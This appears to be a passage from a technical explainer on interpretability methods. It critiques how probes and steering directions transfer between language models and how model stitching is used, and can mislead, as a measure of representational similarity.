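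Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective. Small neural networks used as probes are especially good at memorizing, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), a blog post about their paper.

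A selective probe can still detect the wrong property. If the positive reviews in a training set are also longer, one model's probe may detect sentiment while the other's detects length. Both will do well on held-out reviews from the same collection, and their scores will differ only on short positive reviews and long negative ones. Even when both probes detect sentiment, noise can give them different weights.

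### Empathy probes in three language models

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) shows how hard it is to interpret disagreement between separately trained probes. The study compared Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to remove its safety guardrails. Two other language models wrote 50 pairs of texts about situations such as a game in which a player can either collect points or help someone in distress. In each pair, one text followed an instruction to put human wellbeing first and the other an instruction to put the task first. The probe for each of the three models was the direction found by subtracting its average activations on the task-first texts from those on the wellbeing-first texts.

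Each probe worked almost perfectly in its own model. On 15 held-out pairs, Cadile found an AUROC between 0.996 and 1.00 at each model's best layer. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen empathic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-empathic one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Cadile then used 12 new texts written by Phi-3 that people had rated for empathy. The scores from Phi-3's probe correlated with the ratings at 0.71. Cadile reports "cross-model agreement" of only −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for Dolphin's. Cadile's explanation is that each model represents empathy along its own directions, so a direction in Phi-3 does not have the same coordinates in Qwen or Dolphin.

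A difference in coordinates between the models cannot explain the low correlations. It could if someone had copied a probe's weights from one model to another, but that was impossible here because the models' activation vectors have 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 coordinates. Each probe must have taken its own model's activations as input, so rotating all of Qwen's activations and its probe together would not change any score.

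Copying a probe's weights directly between models of equal width would have been informative only if it had worked. Suppose one network is an exact copy of toy network A, rotated by 90 degrees. The probe (1, 0) reads the first unit in A, but in the rotated copy it reads what was A's second unit, up to sign, and the correlation between the two sets of readings is zero. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. We would therefore expect low agreement between unaligned coordinates even if the two models had identical geometry. High agreement would be evidence that the models share native axes.

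Cadile's result has simpler explanations. With 12 texts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.44 to 0.68, so the study cannot rule out substantial agreement. The Qwen and Dolphin probes also classified only 41.7% and 58.3% of the new texts correctly as empathic or non-empathic, so they may have failed to generalize from the original texts to Phi-3's, whether or not the models share axes.

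A correlated cue could cause such a failure. The instructions for the original texts changed the focus on the task as well as the empathy, and Cadile suggests that Phi-3's probe may detect the absence of task focus. All of Phi-3's scores were negative, but this is weak evidence because the scores have no natural zero point. A control with 100 random directions provides a stronger hint. Their AUROCs averaged 0.50 but had a standard deviation of 0.24, more than twice what we would expect if the two groups of texts differed only by chance. The groups therefore probably differ in some broad way that many directions can detect. Removing 41 words related to empathy did not lower the AUROC of Phi-3's probe, but this rules out only those words as the cue.

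### Two transfer laws

A proper test of whether two directions correspond needs a map between the models. Let h_A and h_B be the two models' activations for the same input, and suppose that

h_B = M h_A + b

for some matrix M and constant shift b. If we steer model A by adding a vector δ to its activations, the corresponding activations in B are

M(h_A + δ) + b = h_B + Mδ

The shift b does not affect the difference, so the matching steering direction in B is Mδ.

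A probe computes a number, w·h_A. To get the same number from B's activations, we need the reverse map, h_A = N h_B + c. Substituting it gives

w·h_A = w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The matching probe in B is therefore Nᵀw, and the constant w·c only shifts its threshold. The forward map transfers a steering direction, while the transpose of the reverse map transfers a probe.

For toy networks A and C, whose first units differ by a factor of ten, the two laws give the vectors from the earlier example: (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) as a steering direction and (0.1, 1) as a probe. The cosine between these two vectors is

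(10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / (√101 × √1.01) = 0.198

so they are about 79 degrees apart. If we used (0.1, 1) to steer C, it would have the effect of (0.01, 1) in A and would barely change the first unit. If we used (10, 1) as a probe, it would read 100 for input 1 and 1 for input 2, although A's probe reads 1 for both.

The two laws are consistent because the transferred push changes the transferred probe's reading by exactly as much as the original push changes the original probe's reading. In A, pushing by (1, 1) raises the probe's reading by 2. In C, the reading also rises by (0.1, 1)·(10, 1) = 2. If M is a rotation, N is its transpose, so Nᵀ equals M and both laws give the same vector.

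Maps between real models are approximate, and maps between models of different widths have no exact inverse. Researchers therefore estimate M and N separately, or train them together so that each roughly undoes the other. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) trains them together and uses both laws to transfer sparse autoencoders, in which each latent has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activations.

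### How well probes and steering directions transfer

Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of models from the same family, trained on the same data. They trained probes for eight yes-or-no classification tasks on the smaller of two Pythia models, then applied them to the larger one through a map between the two models. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Chen and colleagues also used a map to transfer steering vectors from a Gemma model with two billion parameters to one with nine billion. These vectors make a model answer in a different language. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as the larger model's own, and for others it had almost no effect.

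These experiments tested probes and steering directions on different models, so they cannot show whether probes transfer better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared both on the same three models from different developers, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It used two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review.

They first showed that the best probe and the best steering direction differ even within one model. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two classes and Σ is the covariance within each class, they considered directions proportional to

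(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ gives a probe that compensates for noise, while a very large λ gives the mean difference Δμ. In the earlier example, where two units have the same noise but only the first carries the signal, the mean difference is (1, 0) and the best probe is (1, −1). In all three models, probes worked best at a fairly small λ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering worked best closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

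Sadeghi and Becker mapped between the models with ridge regressions fitted on 12,800 pieces of neutral text from Wikipedia. They fitted these maps without the labels or the texts used to test the concepts, so the maps could not learn the task. They then transferred each model's probe and mean difference to the other two models. A transferred probe's score is the amount by which its AUROC exceeds 0.5, divided by the same amount for the target model's own probe. A transferred steering direction's score is its effect divided by that of the target's own mean difference.

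The table shows the range over the six ordered pairs of models, including controls that used the wrong law or a rotation.

| What moved, and how | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, by the probe law | 81% to 91% | 86% to 91% |
| Probe, by the steering law | 10% to 87% | −10% to 86% |
| Probe, by the best rotation | 80% to 93% | 57% to 95% |
| Mean difference, by the steering law | 44% to 69% | 65% to 93% |
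| Mean difference, by the probe law | −13% to 61% | 5% to 85% |

The correct law always worked better than the wrong one. The difference was largest with Gemma, where probes transferred into the model using the steering law lost nearly all their accuracy. With the correct laws, transfer preserved less of steering's effect than of probing's performance in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

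This is weaker evidence of a general difference than it seems. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a score of at least 80% as strong sharing and one below 50% as weak sharing. By these criteria, one of the 12 combinations shared only the probe, two shared both, and nine were inconclusive. The combinations also come from only three models, so one unusual model would affect many of them.

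The two percentages also measure different things. An AUROC near 1 hardly falls when a probe gets moderately worse. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred probe separates the classes by a third less, the transferred probe's AUROC is still about 0.90, or 84% of the original's advantage over chance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation directly, transferred probes kept 65–79% of it, and steering kept a smaller share than probes in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with 11 when probes were scored by AUROC. The maps also fit the relevant texts poorly, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text. Some of the steering loss may therefore come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

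The probes transferred well, which shows that the models share information about both concepts in a form that a general linear map can align. A rotation did about as well in 10 of the 12 cases, which suggests that much of the relevant geometry is shared too. But a probe that separates two classes well can still work when its direction is considerably off, and the researchers did not test steering with a rotation.

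A direction taken from one model can steer another without aligning with the second model's own direction. After transfer into Gemma, LLaMA's and Qwen's sentiment directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no closer than directions made from shuffled labels, but they still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Comparing the vectors directly would not have revealed this shared effect. Gemma's mean difference barely worked as a probe, so most of it probably lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

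### Model stitching

*Model stitching* transfers a whole block of layers. Researchers run an input through the first part of one network, the sender, convert the activations with a trained connecting layer, and let the last part of another network, the receiver, finish the computation. If f_A is the sender's first part, g_B is the receiver's last part and T is the connecting layer, the stitched network computes

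g_B(T(f_A(x)))

Only T changes during training. It is usually a linear map plus a constant so that it cannot learn much of the task by itself.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak popularized it in 2021 as a way to compare representations. They used it to argue that good image networks trained with and without labels have similar representations, as Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) recount in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a connecting layer that mixed the channels at each image position without combining positions. They considered two networks compatible if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver. They expected stitching to fail between networks that had the same architecture but very different internal representations.

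Chen and colleagues' maps also allow stitching between language models. They measured the loss in predicting the next token, for which lower is better.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
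| Gemma 2, 2 billion and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models still predicted text fairly well, so the maps cannot have destroyed most of the information. But none did better than the smaller model alone. Mapping the smaller model's activations to the larger model and back added less than 1% to the loss, so information lost in the map does not explain the poor result when Gemma's smaller model was stitched into the larger one. The larger model probably needs information that the smaller one never computed, or needs the information in a form that a linear map cannot produce.

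Insulla and colleagues derived a guarantee for the connection between stitching and regression. Let R be the receiver's squared error, let e be the mean squared error of the best linear map from the sender's layer to the receiver's, and suppose that the rest of the receiver never magnifies a difference by more than a factor of κ. Stitching then adds at most

κ²e + 2κ√(eR)

to the error. With e = 0.01 and R = 0.05, this is about 0.05 if κ is 1 but about 1.4 if κ is 10. A good linear fit therefore guarantees good stitching only if later layers do not amplify the remaining mismatch.

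However, good stitching does not guarantee a good linear fit. The clearest example is stitching just before a linear output layer. Suppose the sender's output is W_A f_A(x) and the receiver's output layer is W_B. If W_B can produce every possible output, we can choose the stitching map T so that W_B T = W_A. The stitched network then reproduces the sender's outputs exactly, so its accuracy gives no evidence about the receiver's representation.

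### Stitching networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether networks known to rely on different properties of an image could be stitched together. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to recognize digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. Another learned to identify the background colour while the digits varied at random. They then trained the connecting layer on images in which each digit always had its own background colour, so both networks could identify the correct class. Stitching the colour network into the shape network worked at all five positions tested, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

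One possible explanation is that the colour network still passed some information about shape to the connecting layer. To exclude this, another network was trained on images with a background colour but no digit, then stitched into one trained on greyscale digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every position, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Since the images contained no information about shape, the connecting layer must have translated each colour into activations that the digit network classifies as a particular digit.

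The sender does not have to be a network. Smith and colleagues replaced a sender's activations with noisy copies of random vectors, one vector per class. An ImageNet classifier receiving these copies reached 96.6% accuracy when they were inserted before its third block of layers and 100% at all later positions, compared with 76.1% on real photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when they were inserted before the first or second block.

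This is possible because, if ten classes form tight clusters whose centres are linearly independent, some linear map sends those centres to any ten points we choose. The connecting layer only has to send each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to the right class. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues made the artificial clusters overlap by adding more noise. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one. When they stitched at the later layers, the combined network classified each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2 and so on, with the usual accuracy.

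Several of these experiments trained the connecting layer on a task the receiver had never learned, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. But the first colour-and-shape experiment followed their procedure and gave the same result. Stitching accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two classifiers use the same information, especially near the output, where classes form separate clusters.

A failure to stitch is also ambiguous. Training may not have found a suitable map even if one exists, or the sender may separate the classes less well. Layer position is not a reliable guide to whether stitching will work either. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) reports unexpectedly high accuracy for stitched small image networks, even when a late layer of one fed into a much earlier layer of another.

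### Stitching that accounts for what a network ignores

*Direct matching* makes stitching stricter by training the connecting layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same input, instead of training it on the task. Chen and colleagues used this method in their experiments. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) recommend it in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* as a compromise between measures of geometry and measures of behaviour.

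Direct matching does not fully solve the problem. If colour and shape always go together in the training images, a linear map can still learn to predict the receiver's activations for each digit from the sender's activations for the matching colour. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found that even direct matching gave high similarity between the deep layers of networks that used different cues.

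Their remedy uses inputs that look the same to the sender but may look different to the receiver:

1. Take a training image x and record the sender's activations f_A(x).
2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust it until its activations f_A(x′) are almost equal to f_A(x).
3. Train the connecting layer on these artificial images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, comparing its predictions with the receiver's.

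Suppose the sender uses only colour and the receiver only shape. If x is an image of a 7 on a red background, the artificial image x′ may be a red patch with no recognizable digit. The sender responds to x′ as it does to x, but the receiver does not. The connecting layer therefore learns the wrong target, and the stitched network fails on real images. If both networks ignore the same differences, the receiver's response to x′ is close to its response to x, and the stitched network still works.

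Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four networks into a classifier trained on CIFAR-10: the classifier itself, one with a different random seed, one first trained without labels, and one trained on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the category. Ordinary stitching produced high agreement in the deep layers for all four. With the new method, agreement fell faster for each successive network in this list, and it soon dropped to chance for the one that used the coloured pixel.

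As a control, the connecting layer was trained on the artificial images with the original category labels instead of the receiver's responses. Agreement was about as high as with ordinary stitching, so the artificial images still contained the information the sender needed, and the lower scores came from the receiver's different response to them.

Robust networks are trained to resist *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these networks were similar to non-robust ones, but the new method showed clear differences. It also showed more similarity between two robust networks than in any other pairing.

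A test that uses images built from noise may be too strict for some purposes. These images are unlike anything the networks were trained on, and two networks may respond differently to them even if they process every natural image the same way. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are.

### What transfer adds to a similarity score

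Transfer can test a single direction, while most similarity scores average over many. For example, applying the probe (0, 1) from toy network C to D would show that D does not distinguish inputs 2 and 4, a difference that barely affects CKA.

Interventions can also show whether a network uses the information it contains. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to receive a series of symbols and then output the same number of response symbols. The paper's method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the task-relevant activity into a few coordinates. It then replaces those coordinates in one network with the values from another and checks whether the altered network outputs the other's count. The transfer has to work in both directions and between two states of the same network.

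Between two recurrent networks with different seeds, the count transferred at both the input layer and the hidden state, even though RSA gave a low score at the input layer. Between a recurrent network and a transformer, the transfer mostly failed, even though their hidden states had fairly high RSA and CKA scores. The recurrent network carries its count forward in its hidden state, whereas the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at every step, so changing its hidden state at one step has little effect on its later answers. The similarity scores captured the geometry correctly but could not detect this difference in how the networks use it.

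Ordinary stitching misses some of these differences because it works in one direction and replaces the receiver's entire state. For example, networks F and G have identical hidden layers but different outputs. Stitching F's hidden layer into G's output layer works perfectly because G's output layer uses the unit that F itself never uses. In Grant's recurrent networks, stitching was nearly perfect even when the map could pass only two dimensions, but exchanging part of the state in both directions required about four.

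All of these experiments, including the two-way transfers, used maps that can mix units, so none of them tests for shared native axes.
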